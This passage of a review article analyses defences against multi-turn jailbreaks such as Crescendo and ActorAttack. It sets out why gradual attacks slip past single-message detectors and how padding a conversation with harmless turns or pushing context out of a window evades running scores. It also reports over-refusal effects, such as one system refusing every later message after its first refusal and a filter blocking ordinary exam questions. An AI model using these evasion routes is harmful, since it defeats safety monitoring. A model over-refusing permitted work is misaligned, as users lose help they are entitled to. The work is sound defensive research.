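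Giving the detector more history made it worse on Llama. Against the real conversations, the AUROC was 0.81 for single messages, 0.76 for three and 0.74 for all the user's messages together. Sheta and colleagues suggest that harmless text dilutes the signal from the one message that stands out. The single-message version still caught only about half of the attacks when its threshold allowed false alarms on 10% of harmless conversations. On Qwen2.5-7B, every version was close to chance, and scoring the whole history worked slightly better than the rest, so short windows are not better for every model.

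GradSafe failed to detect automated Crescendo attacks. On 149 successful attacks, its AUROC was 0.50 when it was given single messages, which is no better than chance. With three messages the AUROC fell to 0.31, meaning that it generally scored the attacks as less harmful than ordinary conversations. The attacks were not designed to evade GradSafe. The attacker's messages were polite and formal, and the harmful content usually appeared in the model's answers, which GradSafe was not given.

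### When no single message is revealing

GradSafe failed because, as with Microsoft's prompt filter, there was no alarming message to detect. This illustrates a structural objection to single-message classifiers. According to *Cognitive Firewall* (2026), multi-turn attacks use different techniques but share this lack of an alarming message. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* relates the problem to an older distinction in dialogue research between scoring separate utterances and tracking the state of a conversation.

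Bayes' rule makes the objection precise. Let an attack be a conversation with a harmful purpose. After a message p_t, the odds of an attack are

odds(attack | p_t) = odds(attack) × P(p_t | attack) / P(p_t | harmless)

The last fraction compares how often the message occurs in attacks and in harmless conversations. If the message is equally common in both, the fraction is 1 and the message provides no evidence. Even a perfect classifier could then do no better than report the overall share of attacks.

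A single-message filter can do little with weak evidence. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is an attack and that a certain message is three times as common in attacks. After that message, the odds of an attack are only about 3 in 1,000, so a filter that refused it would be wrong more than 99% of the time. Several such messages together may justify an alarm, but only if the system carries the evidence from one turn to the next.

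Cunningham and colleagues had a similar problem within a single answer. Their training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to give a verdict at every token. Two exchanges can begin with the same harmless text, after which only one becomes harmful. Ordinary training on such a pair would push the predicted probability of harm towards 0.5 during the shared opening. They therefore gave each token t a weight in the training loss:

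w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s)

Here z_t is the probe's smoothed score at token t, and the sum covers every token the probe scores in the exchange. Tokens that look harmless get very little weight, so the probe can score the opening as harmless and raise its score later. This works because the probe, unlike a single-message classifier, keeps running as new text arrives.

The usual reply to the structural objection is that many real attempts contain a revealing turn, because people get impatient or eventually just ask for what they want. The results on human-written attacks support this. On Llama, single messages were the best input for all six of the tactics that had enough examples to compare. In conversations with seven or more user messages, the AUROC was 0.86 for single messages and 0.74 for the full history.

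In 51 of the 200 Crescendo runs, a technical error left only the original forbidden request, stated openly in one message. Including these runs raised the single-message AUROC from 0.50 to 0.59, which implies an AUROC of about 0.83 for the open requests alone. These runs also provide indirect evidence that GradSafe can detect an explicit request reasonably well and fails on the gradual version largely because it contains no such request.

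One result from Sheta and colleagues fits the reply less well. Of the six tactics, direct requests had the lowest single-message AUROC, 0.76 on 146 human-written attacks, although they should be the easiest to recognise. Direct requests do not always stand out from real traffic, where ordinary users also raise sensitive subjects bluntly.

The reply justifies using a single-message classifier to catch careless attempts with little computation, but it does not show that the classifier is adequate against an adaptive attacker, who can stop sending the kind of message that triggers a refusal. Attacks that get past the classifier will tend to lack a revealing request, so its success rate on all attempts overstates how well it handles the more skilful ones.

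A classifier that reads the model's answer as well as the user's message has more evidence to work with. In the successful Crescendo attacks, the user's messages looked ordinary but the answers contained the harmful content, so this classifier would have had something to detect at the turn where the attack succeeded. However, if each answer supplies only a harmless-looking part of the whole, the evidence is visible only when the turns are read together.

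## Accumulating evidence of risk from turn to turn

The simplest way to read turns together is to keep a running score. Take an invented conversation in which a single-turn classifier gives five successive turns the risk scores 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40. If the threshold for a single turn is 0.50, none of them raises an alarm. Now suppose the system adds the scores up, shrinking the old total by a fifth each time:

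S_t = 0.8 S_(t-1) + x_t

Here x_t is the score of turn t and S_t is the running total, which starts at zero. If the threshold for the total is 0.80, the alarm comes at turn four, when the total reaches 0.85. If a harmless conversation scores 0.15 at every turn, its total levels off at 0.15 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.75, so it never raises an alarm.

The factor of 0.8 determines how quickly the system forgets. The table shows the same invented attack with two other factors.

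| Turn | Score | Total with factor 1 (no forgetting) | Total with factor 0.8 | Total with factor 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 1.50 | 1.08 | 0.69 |

With a factor of 0.5, the system misses the attack. Without forgetting, it catches the attack but also flags the harmless conversation at turn six, and it would eventually flag any conversation whose scores stay above zero. Even a factor of 0.8 works only because it fits these invented scores. A nurse whose questions about overdoses score 0.17 on average would cross the threshold at turn 13. An attacker who put three messages scoring zero between consecutive risky ones would never accumulate a score above 0.62.

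Bayes' rule suggests a different sum. If the messages were independent once the purpose of the conversation is fixed, the system should add logarithms and forget nothing:

log odds_t = log odds_(t-1) + log [P(p_t | attack) / P(p_t | harmless)]

A message that is more common in harmless conversations would then count as evidence against an attack. In the running score no message can do that, and the total falls only as older messages lose weight. If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, seven messages that are each three times as common in attacks would bring the odds of an attack to about 2 to 1. This calculation assumes that the messages are independent, but real messages are not. Someone who asks one question about poisons will probably ask another, whatever the purpose, so adding the evidence from each at full strength counts much of it twice. Reducing the weight of older messages is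 a crude correction for this double counting.

Some systems, such as THRD, combine past and present risk by fixed rules. Others learn from examples which parts of a conversation to remember.

### A learned memory

Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, replace the running total with a memory of 2,048 numbers, and the fixed rate of forgetting with one that depends on the text. A fine-tuned version of BERT, a small language model often used for classification, turns each new message into an embedding e_t, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning. It gives more weight to words that matter for known safety policies. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, then updates the memory:

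h_t = (1 − g_t) ⊙ h_(t-1) + g_t ⊙ c_t

Here h_t is the memory after message t, and c_t is the proposed new content, computed from the message and the old memory. The gate g_t is a list of values between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The network keeps an old entry where the gate is close to 0 and overwrites it where the gate is close to 1. A second gate controls how much of the old memory goes into c_t.

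A final classifier receives the memory and the embedding of the latest message, and returns a probability of harm. It gets the embedding directly so that it can flag a blatantly harmful request without any history. On JailbreakBench, a set of single requests, DeepContext caught every harmful request, with a precision of 0.95.

The formulas describe the user's messages, but the printed transcripts also show scores for the model's answers. In one Crescendo attack, the score begins at 0.11, drops to 0.004 after a harmless answer and stays low through the next exchange. It reaches 0.86 at the fourth user message, which the system blocks. In another transcript, from a public red-teaming event, the system blocks a user just after they ask the model who it thinks they are. The question is harmless in itself, but the user's next message falsely claims authority. An honest user could ask the same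 question, so the memory can also make innocent messages look suspicious.

The training data consists of 437,058 conversations, about 20% of them malicious, and much of it is proprietary. Training uses a focal loss:

L = −(1 − p)² log p

p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. An example with p = 0.9 contributes only 1% of its ordinary loss, while one with p = 0.5 contributes 25%, so training concentrates on the borderline cases.

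Albrethsen and colleagues assembled a test set of 210 multi-turn jailbreaks, written by people and by automated systems, and 800 harmless conversations. DeepContext reached an F1 of 0.84, with a recall of 0.83 and a precision of 0.86. That works out to about 28 false alarms, or 3.5% of the harmless conversations. The best competitors, Llama Prompt Guard 2 and Granite Guardian 3.3, had an F1 of 0.67. Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard both scored 0.51, and Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield scored 0.19.

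The gap is large, but the test does not show that the memory caused it. Albrethsen and colleagues report no version of DeepContext without the recurrent network, so the advantage could come partly from the training data. Some of that data comes from the same sources as the test conversations, although the conversations differ. DeepContext could also have benefited from a difference in length, since the jailbreaks had a median of seven turns and the harmless conversations a median of four. A network that updates its memory at every step can easily learn to treat long conversations as suspicious.

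A side experiment tested the effect of context more directly by giving four language models used as guards either the last five turns or the whole conversation. None did better with the whole conversation, and Llama Guard 4's F1 fell from 0.51 to 0.42. As with GradSafe on Llama, extra harmless text seems to have diluted the signal. More history therefore helps only if the detector can pick out what matters in it.

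DeepContext takes 19 milliseconds per turn on either a large A100 graphics processor or a much smaller T4, and 474 milliseconds without a graphics processor. Its memory has a fixed size, so the work per message does not grow as the conversation gets longer. Its speed advantage over other systems is less clear, because Albrethsen and colleagues give Granite Guardian's time as 125 milliseconds in their results and 1,430 in their discussion.

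They acknowledge some false alarms in conversations where the model calls software functions, because the network occasionally mistakes complicated technical instructions for malicious code. They do not discuss another drawback of a fixed-size memory. If the network overwrites a detail that seemed irrelevant at turn two, it cannot recover that detail when it becomes relevant at turn nine.

### Attention over separate messages

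In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) avoid this loss by keeping the messages separate. Their detector, developed at the security company Zscaler, first uses a multilingual language model with 278 million parameters to process each message by itself. The model produces 768 numbers that summarise the message and another 768 for each token in it. A smaller, four-layer network then compares the summaries and can also go back to individual tokens in any message.

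Both levels use attention, the standard mechanism in language models for deciding which parts of an input to combine. In its basic form, the weight of message i is

a_i = exp(q · k_i / √n) / Σ_j exp(q · k_j / √n)

The list q represents the features that raise a message's weight, k_i represents message i, and n is the length of these lists. Unlike in the running score, a message does not automatically lose weight as it ages, so an early message can still have a large weight if it matches q. The network also receives each message's position and whether the user or the model wrote it.

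When a message arrives, the system encodes it and reruns the second level over all the messages it holds, instead of updating a running memory. It holds at most 24 messages, or about 12 turns, and cuts each to 256 tokens. Encoding 24 messages of that length as one text would require about 38 million (6,144²) token comparisons in each layer. Encoding them separately requires a twenty-fourth as many, and the second level adds relatively few.

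The limit of 24 messages is a strict form of forgetting, because the detector keeps everything inside the window, subject to the cut at 256 tokens, and nothing outside it. If an attacker sets up a misleading story and then chats harmlessly for a dozen turns, the detector no longer receives the story, although the main model may.

Hu, Salih and colleagues trained the detector on 98,626 conversations, 49% of them jailbreaks. The harmless conversations include ordinary chats and others written to resemble attacks in structure, for example by asking steadily more complex questions. The researchers removed any test conversation that shared an opening or an ending with the training data, which left 14,038 test conversations of 2 to 102 messages.

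| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate (conversations) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical attention detector | 92.1% | 2.8% | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 4.3% | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, given the four most recent turns | 36.2% | 3.4% | 0.51 |

The comparison with Claude gives the new detector an advantage, because the Claude models had no training on these particular data. According to the researchers' breakdown, they generated about 55% of the test jailbreaks themselves, and the training set contains the same kinds of attack. Patterns typical of the program that wrote the conversations remain even after duplicates are removed.

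The researchers' tests on parts of their own system are more informative because the training data stay the same. Replacing the second level, which selects evidence, with a plain average of the message summaries lowered recall from 92.1% to 75.6% and raised the false-positive rate from 2.8% to 4.6%. A version that compared the summaries but could not go back to the tokens caught 90.8% of the jailbreaks, but its false-positive rate was 5.1% because it also flagged harmless instructional conversations. A lesson and a gradual jailbreak can both move from general questions to specific ones, so the detector needs the actual words to tell them apart.

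Hu, Salih and colleagues also examined how the detector's attention was distributed across messages. Late messages received far more weight in jailbreaks than in harmless conversations, up to 16 times as much at message 21. They take this as a sign that the detector has learned to recognise escalation, but it could also mean that more jailbreaks than harmless conversations in the sample reached message 21.

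In the main result, the detector gives one verdict per conversation after reading everything up to the last user message, without the final answer. It could return a score after every message, but the tests do not measure how early it would raise an alarm. A conversation counts as a jailbreak if any answer contains harmful content, so a correct verdict may come after the harm. A system called TurnGate addresses the separate task of deciding when to raise an alarm by looking for the earliest turn that would complete a harmful capability.

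The test included 278 harmless conversations of more than 20 messages to check whether the detector was reacting to length. However, Hu, Salih and colleagues report only one false-positive rate for all harmless conversations, so the result of that check is unknown. They leave adaptive attacks, choosing a threshold in new settings and further reducing false positives to future work.

### Keeping a dialogue inside a safe region

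Engineers who design controllers for robots and vehicles often define a set of safe states and limit the controls so that the system cannot leave it. Hu, Robey and Liu (2025) apply this idea to conversations in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*. They treat the user's messages as the controls, and a filter blocks any message that would push the dialogue into an unsafe state.

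A small pretrained model first turns the user's message into an embedding q_t of 768 numbers. The system keeps a dialogue state d_t, also 768 numbers, which starts at zero. Two small networks, f and g, describe how the dialogue develops:

d_t = f(d_(t-1), q_t)

a_t = g(d_t, q_t)

Here a_t is the predicted embedding of the model's answer. Training uses the actual answer to correct these predictions, but the equation that updates the state does not include it. Two conversations with the same user messages would therefore have the same state, even if the model refused in one and helped in the other. This is a serious omission when defending against attacks like Crescendo, which build on what the model has just written.

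A third network predicts how a judge would rate the coming answer from 1 to 5, where only 5 counts as a jailbreak. The filter uses the margin

m(d_(t-1), q_t) = P(5) − max[P(1), P(2), P(3), P(4)]

and blocks the message if m + η ≥ 0, where η is an adjustable safety margin. Since the formula compares the unsafe rating with the most likely safe one, the filter can block a message even when it considers a jailbreak less likely than not. Probabilities of 0.30 for rating 5 and 0.25 for the likeliest safe rating would be enough.

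The neural barrier function is the worst case of this margin over all the messages a user might reasonably send next:

B(d) = max over q of [m(d, q) + η]

If B(d) is negative, no such message is predicted to succeed, and the state is in the safe region. Hu, Robey and Liu prove that a conversation stays safe if, at every turn, the current state is in the safe region and would still be there after whichever next message is worst for safety.

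The proof is valid for the mathematical model, but applying it to a real conversation requires strong assumptions. The learned equations must describe the dialogue correctly, although a chat model can answer the same messages in different ways. The predicted ratings must match the real safety of the answers. The maximum must cover every message a user could reasonably send, and nobody knows how to compute that. Hu, Robey and Liu instead assume that the recorded attack messages were the worst possible ones at each turn. In use, the filter is a classifier that keeps information from earlier turns and checks only the message it has received. The theorem gives no guarantee about its errors on real messages.

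The training conversations came from four automated attacks on GPT-3.5-turbo, with GPT-4o as the judge. Of 5,327 attempts, 2,254 succeeded. Training fits the networks to the answers and the ratings, and also penalises them for predicting a jailbreak too early, on the assumption that all but the last three turns of an attack are still safe. The figure of three is a guess, which the researchers chose because it gave the best balance in their tests.

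They then tested the filter on 200 harmful requests that were not in the training data, using three of the same attack methods. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a rival system, gives the released filter's threshold as η = 0. Most of the headline results use η = 0.001, and the difference matters a lot. The figures below are for GPT-4o.

| Test | No filter | η = 0 | η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, ActorAttack | 60.0% | 21.0% | 3.5% |
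| ASR, Crescendo | 56.5% | 48.5% | 26.0% |
| ASR, Opposite-day (a third automated attack) | 72.5% | 64.5% | 32.5% |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge exam | 87.0% | 85.1% | 62.7% |

At η = 0, the filter hardly helps against Crescendo. At η = 0.001 it helps considerably, but GPT-4o loses more than a quarter of its correct exam answers, because the filter blocks many ordinary questions and the scoring counts those as wrong. Hu, Robey and Liu attribute the blocking to questions on unfamiliar subjects that arrive without context. The problem barely shows on XSTest, the usual check for over-refusal, which uses harmless questions with alarming words. GPT-4o's refusal rate there rises only from 0.4% to 2.6%.

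Such a small change in η has this effect because many margins are close to zero. In one printed attack, the blocked message has a margin of +0.0002, and two earlier messages that the filter let through have margins of about −0.001.

On Llama-3-8B, the researchers compared the filter with fine-tuning the model on the same attack requests, paired with refusals. Fine-tuning gave lower attack success rates than the filter at η = 0 for ActorAttack (7.0% vs. 12.0%) and Crescendo (26.5% vs. 36.0%), but higher rates than the filter at the stricter η = 0.001 for all three attacks. The filter also works on models whose weights are not available and on models it was not trained for. At η = 0.001, it cut Crescendo's success rate from 35.0% to 15.0% on GPT-5, but only from 37.0% to 30.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

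When Hu, Robey and Liu left ActorAttack and Opposite-day out of the training data, the filter still reduced ActorAttack's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 42.5% to 17.5%, and Opposite-day's from 40.5% to 15.0%. Neither attack was designed to evade the filter, and the researchers warn that attackers may develop methods that do. They also mention bias from the judge and the embedding model, and the risk of blocking legitimate conversations on sensitive subjects.

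### Checking a conversation against written rules

SpecGuard gives a reviewer a reason for each alarm because its criteria are written down, whereas these three networks give little more than a score. Li, Chen and colleagues defined 15 propositions that can be true or false at a given turn. Six describe the user's message, such as whether it states a harmful objective or asks the model to continue. Seven describe the answer, such as whether it contains procedural detail or an effective refusal, and two summarise the history. None of the propositions is that the turn is an attack, so none can determine the verdict alone.

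Ten rules specify which combinations are forbidden. Four concern a single turn, and six concern two turns in a row. One of the six reads, in simplified form:

F(harmful objective ∧ X(request to continue ∧ substantive help))

The rule is written in linear temporal logic, a notation engineers use to specify how a system may behave over time. F means "at some turn", X means "at the next turn" and ∧ means "and". The rule matches if the user states a harmful objective and, at the next turn, asks the model to continue and gets substantive help without a refusal.

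Software compiles each rule into a small automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states. The automaton for the rule above has three:

- Searching: no harmful objective is pending.
- Pending: the previous turn stated a harmful objective.
- Violation: the second half of the rule has matched. The automaton never leaves this state.

From the pending state, the automaton moves to violation if the new turn completes the rule, stays pending if the turn only restates a harmful objective, and otherwise returns to searching. By itself, the automaton has a very short memory, because one unrelated turn returns it to searching. The two history propositions provide longer memory by recording that the conversation has an active harmful context or that an earlier turn established an objective.

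SpecGuard has no trained weights. Its developers wrote the propositions and rules from safety policies and research on jailbreaks, and used three collections of conversations, including WildChat, to refine the text patterns. At each turn, 52 pattern matchers look for evidence such as numbered steps, quantities or refusal phrases, in English and Chinese. Six more connect a request to an objective from an earlier turn.

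Li, Chen and colleagues prove that an automaton raises an alarm exactly when the propositions match its rule, assuming that the same text always produces the same propositions and that later messages cannot change earlier ones. The proof neither assumes nor shows that the propositions are correct. If an attacker words a request in a way that no pattern recognises, the proposition stays false and SpecGuard raises no alarm, but the theorem still holds. The proof does ensure that reviewers can trace every alarm to a rule, particular turns and particular phrases. In a check on random sequences of propositions, all 1,652 recorded explanations reproduced their alarms.

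SpecGuard's large lead over the guard models is hard to interpret because those models judged each turn alone. A test with the propositions held fixed is a better measure of the value of connecting turns. On the English part of SafeDialBench, the four single-turn rules alone gave an F1 of 0.899, and adding the six two-turn rules raised it to 0.942. The extra rules caught 172 more harmful dialogues and caused 14 more false alarms. On SafeMTData, a set of ActorAttack conversations and harmless ones, they caught 184 more and caused 5 more false alarms. On the Chinese part of SafeDialBench, they caught only 25 more.

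Most detections thus needed only a single turn, provided that SpecGuard could read both the request and the answer. One of the four single-turn rules also uses a history proposition, so the six extra rules may not account for all of SpecGuard's gain from earlier turns.

The false-positive rate was 2.8% on the Chinese dialogues, 3.6% on SafeMTData and 10.7% on the English dialogues. These rates may not carry over to ordinary users, because SafeDialBench consists of attempts to provoke unsafe answers and its harmless dialogues are mostly ones in which the model resisted. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, because SpecGuard averaged 13.8 milliseconds per turn on an ordinary Apple processor.

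Li, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that publishing the rules could help attackers evade them, but expect defenders to benefit more. They tested the rules on fixed dialogues, so the results do not show how quickly an adaptive attacker would find wording that the patterns miss. Once someone notices a gap, a written rule is easier to correct than a network, which usually needs retraining.

None of the four systems' papers uses another of the systems as a baseline, and their F1 scores are not directly comparable. SpecGuard scored 0.942 on the English dialogues and DeepContext scored 0.84 on its own test, but 55% of SpecGuard's dialogues were harmful, compared with 21% of DeepContext's conversations. If SpecGuard kept its recall of 96.9% and its false-positive rate of 10.7% on a set with DeepContext's proportions, its F1 would be about 0.82.

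## Asking a language model to infer the purpose of a conversation

Instead of adding up scores or matching rules, a system can ask a language model to read the exchange and state what the user appears to want before the main model answers. *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (2024) describes an early version that needs no training. The model first writes a statement of purpose, z, and then its answer, r:

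z = M(x, a)

r = M(x, a, z)

The user's request is x, the instruction to analyse it is a, and the model's analysis is z. If z describes a harmful purpose, the model should refuse. Nothing forces it to, but z is now part of the text it uses to write its answer.

*Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) describes fine-tuning the model to do this analysis. GPT-4.1 wrote the example analyses, and when a harmful request was disguised, the instructions given to GPT-4.1 included the request's real aim. The fine-tuned model therefore learns from analyses written with that information, but later has to produce similar ones without it.

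*A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) re-tested the prompted version and other training-free methods on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Methods that change the model's input, including this one, tended to reduce unsafe behaviour, but they could also make answers less truthful or more biased and make models refuse more harmless requests.

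Three more recent methods extend the idea to conversations. They differ mainly in how much of the conversation the judging model receives.

### Inferring purpose from the request and the answer

Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional Intention Inference Enhances LLMs’ Defense Against Multi-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, infer the purpose twice, once from the user's message and once from the model's answer. In the notation used so far, the two steps are

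(I, d) = C_request(p_t)

(I, d) = C_answer(r_t)

I is a written statement of the likely purpose, and d is 1 if the system should refuse and 0 if not. C is a language model that receives different instructions for each step.

The forward step runs before the main model answers. If it returns 0, the main model writes an answer from the new message and the full history. The backward step then infers from that answer what a user who wanted it might be trying to do. The user receives the answer only if both steps return 0.

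Tong and colleagues describe the method as following the user's intent through the conversation, but neither formula includes the history. The judge receives only the latest message or the latest answer, so the forward step is in effect pretext stripping.

The forward step therefore cannot judge a bare request to continue, but the backward step can still catch the answer if it is harmful in itself.

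The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3.1-8B. The last column shows the lowest rate among seven other defences in the same test.

| Test | No defence | Bidirectional inference | Best other defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo, JailbreakBench requests | 23.0% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| ActorAttack, JailbreakBench requests | 47.0% | 0.0% | 23.0% |
| Crescendo, HarmBench requests | 22.5% | 1.0% | 6.5% |
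| ActorAttack, HarmBench requests | 37.5% | 0.5% | 26.5% |
| MHJ, 144 human-written attacks | 57.9% | 1.4% | 14.1% |

The next-best defence on MHJ was SelfDefense, in which a model reads the draft answer and decides whether it is harmful. This resembles the backward step without the question about purpose, but the gap between 14.1% and 1.4% could come from the forward step, the question about purpose, or a stricter instruction. Tong and colleagues report which step caught the attempts, but not how well each step works alone.

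The forward step caught most of the ActorAttack attempts, so those attacks must have contained messages whose purpose was clear without the earlier turns. The backward step caught most attempts that relied on role-play. Many Crescendo attempts passed both steps, but the final answers were harmless.

The Crescendo result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Without a defence, the attack succeeded less than a quarter of the time, whereas it achieved 74.2% of the harmful aims against the same model in the tests for *TRACE*, which allowed three attempts per aim. The MHJ result is more convincing because the attack success rate without a defence was high, although people had written those messages in advance and could not adapt them to the defence.

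The effect on harmless users is largely unknown. Tong and colleagues measured usefulness on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and found that the model kept most of its quality. They did not test harmless questions that sound dangerous, which a strict judge is most likely to refuse, as SAGE did on XSTest.

### Separate judgements of the request, the history and the answer

THRD, the system by Ma and colleagues, does give a judge the history, but keeps that judgement separate from its score for the current request. It has four components:

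- The Turn-level Risk Assessor gives the current request a score, R_t, from 1 to 5.
- The Historical Context Analyzer reads the conversation in order and labels it safe or unsafe. It looks for features such as role-play, for increasingly sensitive topics, and for earlier turns that form steps towards a harmful aim.
- The Response Evaluator decides whether an answer may help with later harm. It runs only in certain cases, such as after a medium-risk request or late in the conversation.
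- The Decision Module combines the results by a formula.

The first three are prompts to a language model, so the system needs no training. The formula is

F_t = R_t + Λ(R_t) × √(αh² + βa²)

Λ(R_t) = 1 − (R_t − 1) / 4

Here h equals a fixed number γ if the history judgement at the previous turn was "unsafe", and 0 otherwise. Likewise, a equals γ if the previous answer may have helped with harm. The weights α and β set how much each warning counts. If F_t has not fallen over three successive turns, the system adds a further penalty.

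The main model answers normally if the total is at most 2.0, answers under safety constraints if it is above 2.0 and up to 3.5, and refuses if it is above 3.5. The table shows the effect with invented weights (α = β = 1 and γ = 2) and no penalty for rising scores.

| Score of the current request | No warning | Warning about the last answer | Warnings about the last answer and the history |
|---|---|---|---|
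| 1 | 1.0, normal | 3.0, constrained | 3.8, refusal |
| 2 | 2.0, normal | 3.5, constrained | 4.1, refusal |
| 3 | 3.0, constrained | 4.0, refusal | 4.4, refusal |
| 4 | 4.0, refusal | 4.5, refusal | 4.7, refusal |

A partly helpful answer therefore makes the system stricter at the next turn. The factor Λ falls from 1 to 0 as the request's own score rises, so the warnings have the most influence when the new request looks harmless. This suits defence against a slow attack, but with these weights the system would refuse even a message of thanks after two warnings.

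Both warnings come from the previous turn, so they cannot reflect a harmful aim that becomes visible only in the message that completes it. In that case, the system has to use that message's score, not the latest history judgement, to stop the attack.

Ma and colleagues tested the system against X-Teaming and against Tempest, an automated attack that explores many branches of a conversation. With the HarmBench requests, X-Teaming's success rate fell from 100% to 4.0% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 86.7% to 1.6% on Llama-3-8B. Tempest's success rate fell from about 84% on both models to 2.1% on Qwen and 0.6% on Llama.

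They then removed parts of the system and repeated the X-Teaming test on Llama-3-8B:

| Version | ASR |
|---|---|
| No defence | 86.7% |
| Request score only | 33.3% |
| Without the request score | 25.4% |
| Without the history judgement | 26.1% |
| Without the answer judgement | 17.1% |
| Complete system | 1.6% |

Scoring each request individually prevented more than half of the successful attacks. Also judging the history and answers prevented most of the rest. The order of the earlier turns seems to matter less than their content, at least against Tempest, where shuffling the history raised the ASR only from 0.7% to 1.3% on Qwen and from 0.8% to 1.2% on Llama.

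Ma and colleagues also report that THRD first refused more than 70% of the X-Teaming attacks at turn two or later. This alone does not show that the system needed the history, since the second message may have revealed the attack's purpose by itself. Almost all refusals came within three turns, and the researchers expect attacks that spread their purpose over longer conversations to be harder to catch.

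THRD raised Llama's refusal rate on XSTest by 2.8 percentage points, to 18.8%, and raised Qwen's by the same amount. Scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics fell by at most 1.5 points. Most false alarms came from the request score, which reacted to words like "kill" in a question about stopping a computer process.

However, XSTest consists of single questions, so it cannot measure false alarms caused by the conversation history or earlier answers. It also cannot measure the effect of THRD's rule that, after one refusal, the system refuses every later message in the conversation without evaluating it. If a harmless user asked ten sensitive questions and THRD had an independent 2.8% probability of wrongly refusing each, the chance that a wrong refusal would block the rest of the conversation would be 1 − 0.972^10, or about 25%.

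Without this rule, X-Teaming's success rate on Llama-3-8B would have been 5.2% instead of 1.6%. That reduction might justify the rule for a high-security service, but it seems too small to justify it for a general chatbot. Ma and colleagues also say the rule may be too conservative for general use.

THRD is also slow. On one RTX 4090 graphics card, the judgements took about 15 seconds per turn with Qwen and 22 with Llama, compared with milliseconds for DeepContext or SpecGuard. Reading the history accounted for most of the delay.

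### Weighing two readings of the same conversation

*TRACE* describes a model that writes a safety assessment before every answer. The user sees only the answer. The assessment has four parts:

1. The model lists any manipulation cues it finds and the turns in which they occur. There are 11 possible cues, including claims of authority, gradual escalation and attempts to exploit an earlier refusal.
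2. It writes the strongest case for a benign reading of the conversation and the strongest case for an adversarial one. It scores the plausibility of each from 1 to 10.
3. It gives the conversation an overall risk score from 1 to 5.
4. It chooses an action. A risk score of 1 or 2 means ALLOW (answer fully), 3 means CAUTION (help only in general terms), and 4 or 5 means DECLINE.

The two plausibility scores are independent, so both can be high or both low. The model chooses the risk score from written criteria rather than calculating it from these two scores. The boundary between 3 and 4 depends on whether a helpful answer to the current message would have to contain harmful material. In one printed conversation about malware, the benign reading scores 6 and the adversarial reading 5. The risk score is nevertheless 3, because the user's questions have narrowed towards ways of evading security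 software, and the model gives only a general overview.

Considering both readings is meant to stop the model from settling on the first one. The idea comes from the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method designed to keep intelligence analysts from looking only for evidence that supports their first explanation.

The developers collected 4,000 adversarial conversations from five automated attacks, 2,400 benign conversations on ordinary topics, and 600 conversations that were sensitive but benign. They made the last group by taking harmless requests that sound dangerous and adding up to three earlier turns that build towards them. These conversations give the model examples of escalation without a harmful aim. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the example assessments, one for each turn.

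The first of two training stages was supervised fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B learned to reproduce the assessment and the answer from 12,500 examples, each containing a conversation up to a certain turn. The developers replaced the original answer with a refusal wherever the action was DECLINE.

The second stage used reinforcement learning on 5,700 examples. The model wrote eight versions of each assessment and answer, and training made the better versions more likely. For each version, the advantage was

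A = 0.3 ΔR_risk + 0.2 ΔR_cues + 0.5 ΔR_consistency

Each ΔR is the difference between a version's reward and the average reward for the eight versions. The rewards depend on whether the risk score and cues are correct, whether the answer fits the right action, and whether the action fits the risk score. A risk score one point too low carries twice the penalty of one that is a point too high. Refusing a request that deserves a full answer carries the same penalty as giving harmful content.

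Over seven multi-turn attacks, the model trained with TRACE had an average attack success rate of 14.5%, compared with 74.9% for the undefended model. The strongest baseline, at 31.4%, was STAIR, a model trained to reason about safety on single requests. TRACE averaged 29.0% after its first training stage, and the second stage halved that rate. The test used 120 harmful aims that were not in the training data.

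TRACE's lead over STAIR is much smaller on attacks it wasn't trained on. On the five attacks that supplied its training conversations, TRACE averages 12.5% and STAIR 35.2%. On the other two, TRACE averages 19.6% and STAIR 22.1%. TRACE clearly improves on the undefended model in both groups, but much of its advantage over STAIR, which is also a reasoning model, may come from training on the same attacks.

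Repeated attempts also remain a problem. With the defence in place, an automated attack that made ten independent single-message attempts succeeded for 38.3% of the aims, compared with 90.8% without it.

In its developers' tests, TRACE had little effect on how often the model answered harmless requests. It fully answered 93.0% of the requests in PHTest, a set of 2,077 harmless requests that sound harmful, while the undefended model answered 93.2%. On XSTest, it answered 93.6%, slightly more than the undefended model. STAIR answered only 44.1% on PHTest and 62.0% on XSTest. TRACE's assessment added an average of 251 tokens per turn in ordinary conversations and 521 during attacks.

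Both over-refusal tests again consist of single requests. In ordinary multi-turn conversations, TRACE almost never found a cue. The results include no refusal rate for long, legitimate conversations about subjects like poisons or malware, where a harmless user's questions may well become more specific.

This balance depends on the training. For one variant of TRACE, the developers simplified the reward for the answer and left the sensitive but benign conversations out of the second stage of training. X-Teaming's success rate fell from 20.8% to 0.8%, but refusals on PHTest rose from 7.0% to 36.7%. The variant still wrote and scored both readings, so considering a benign explanation does not by itself prevent unnecessary refusals.

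### Whether text reveals purpose

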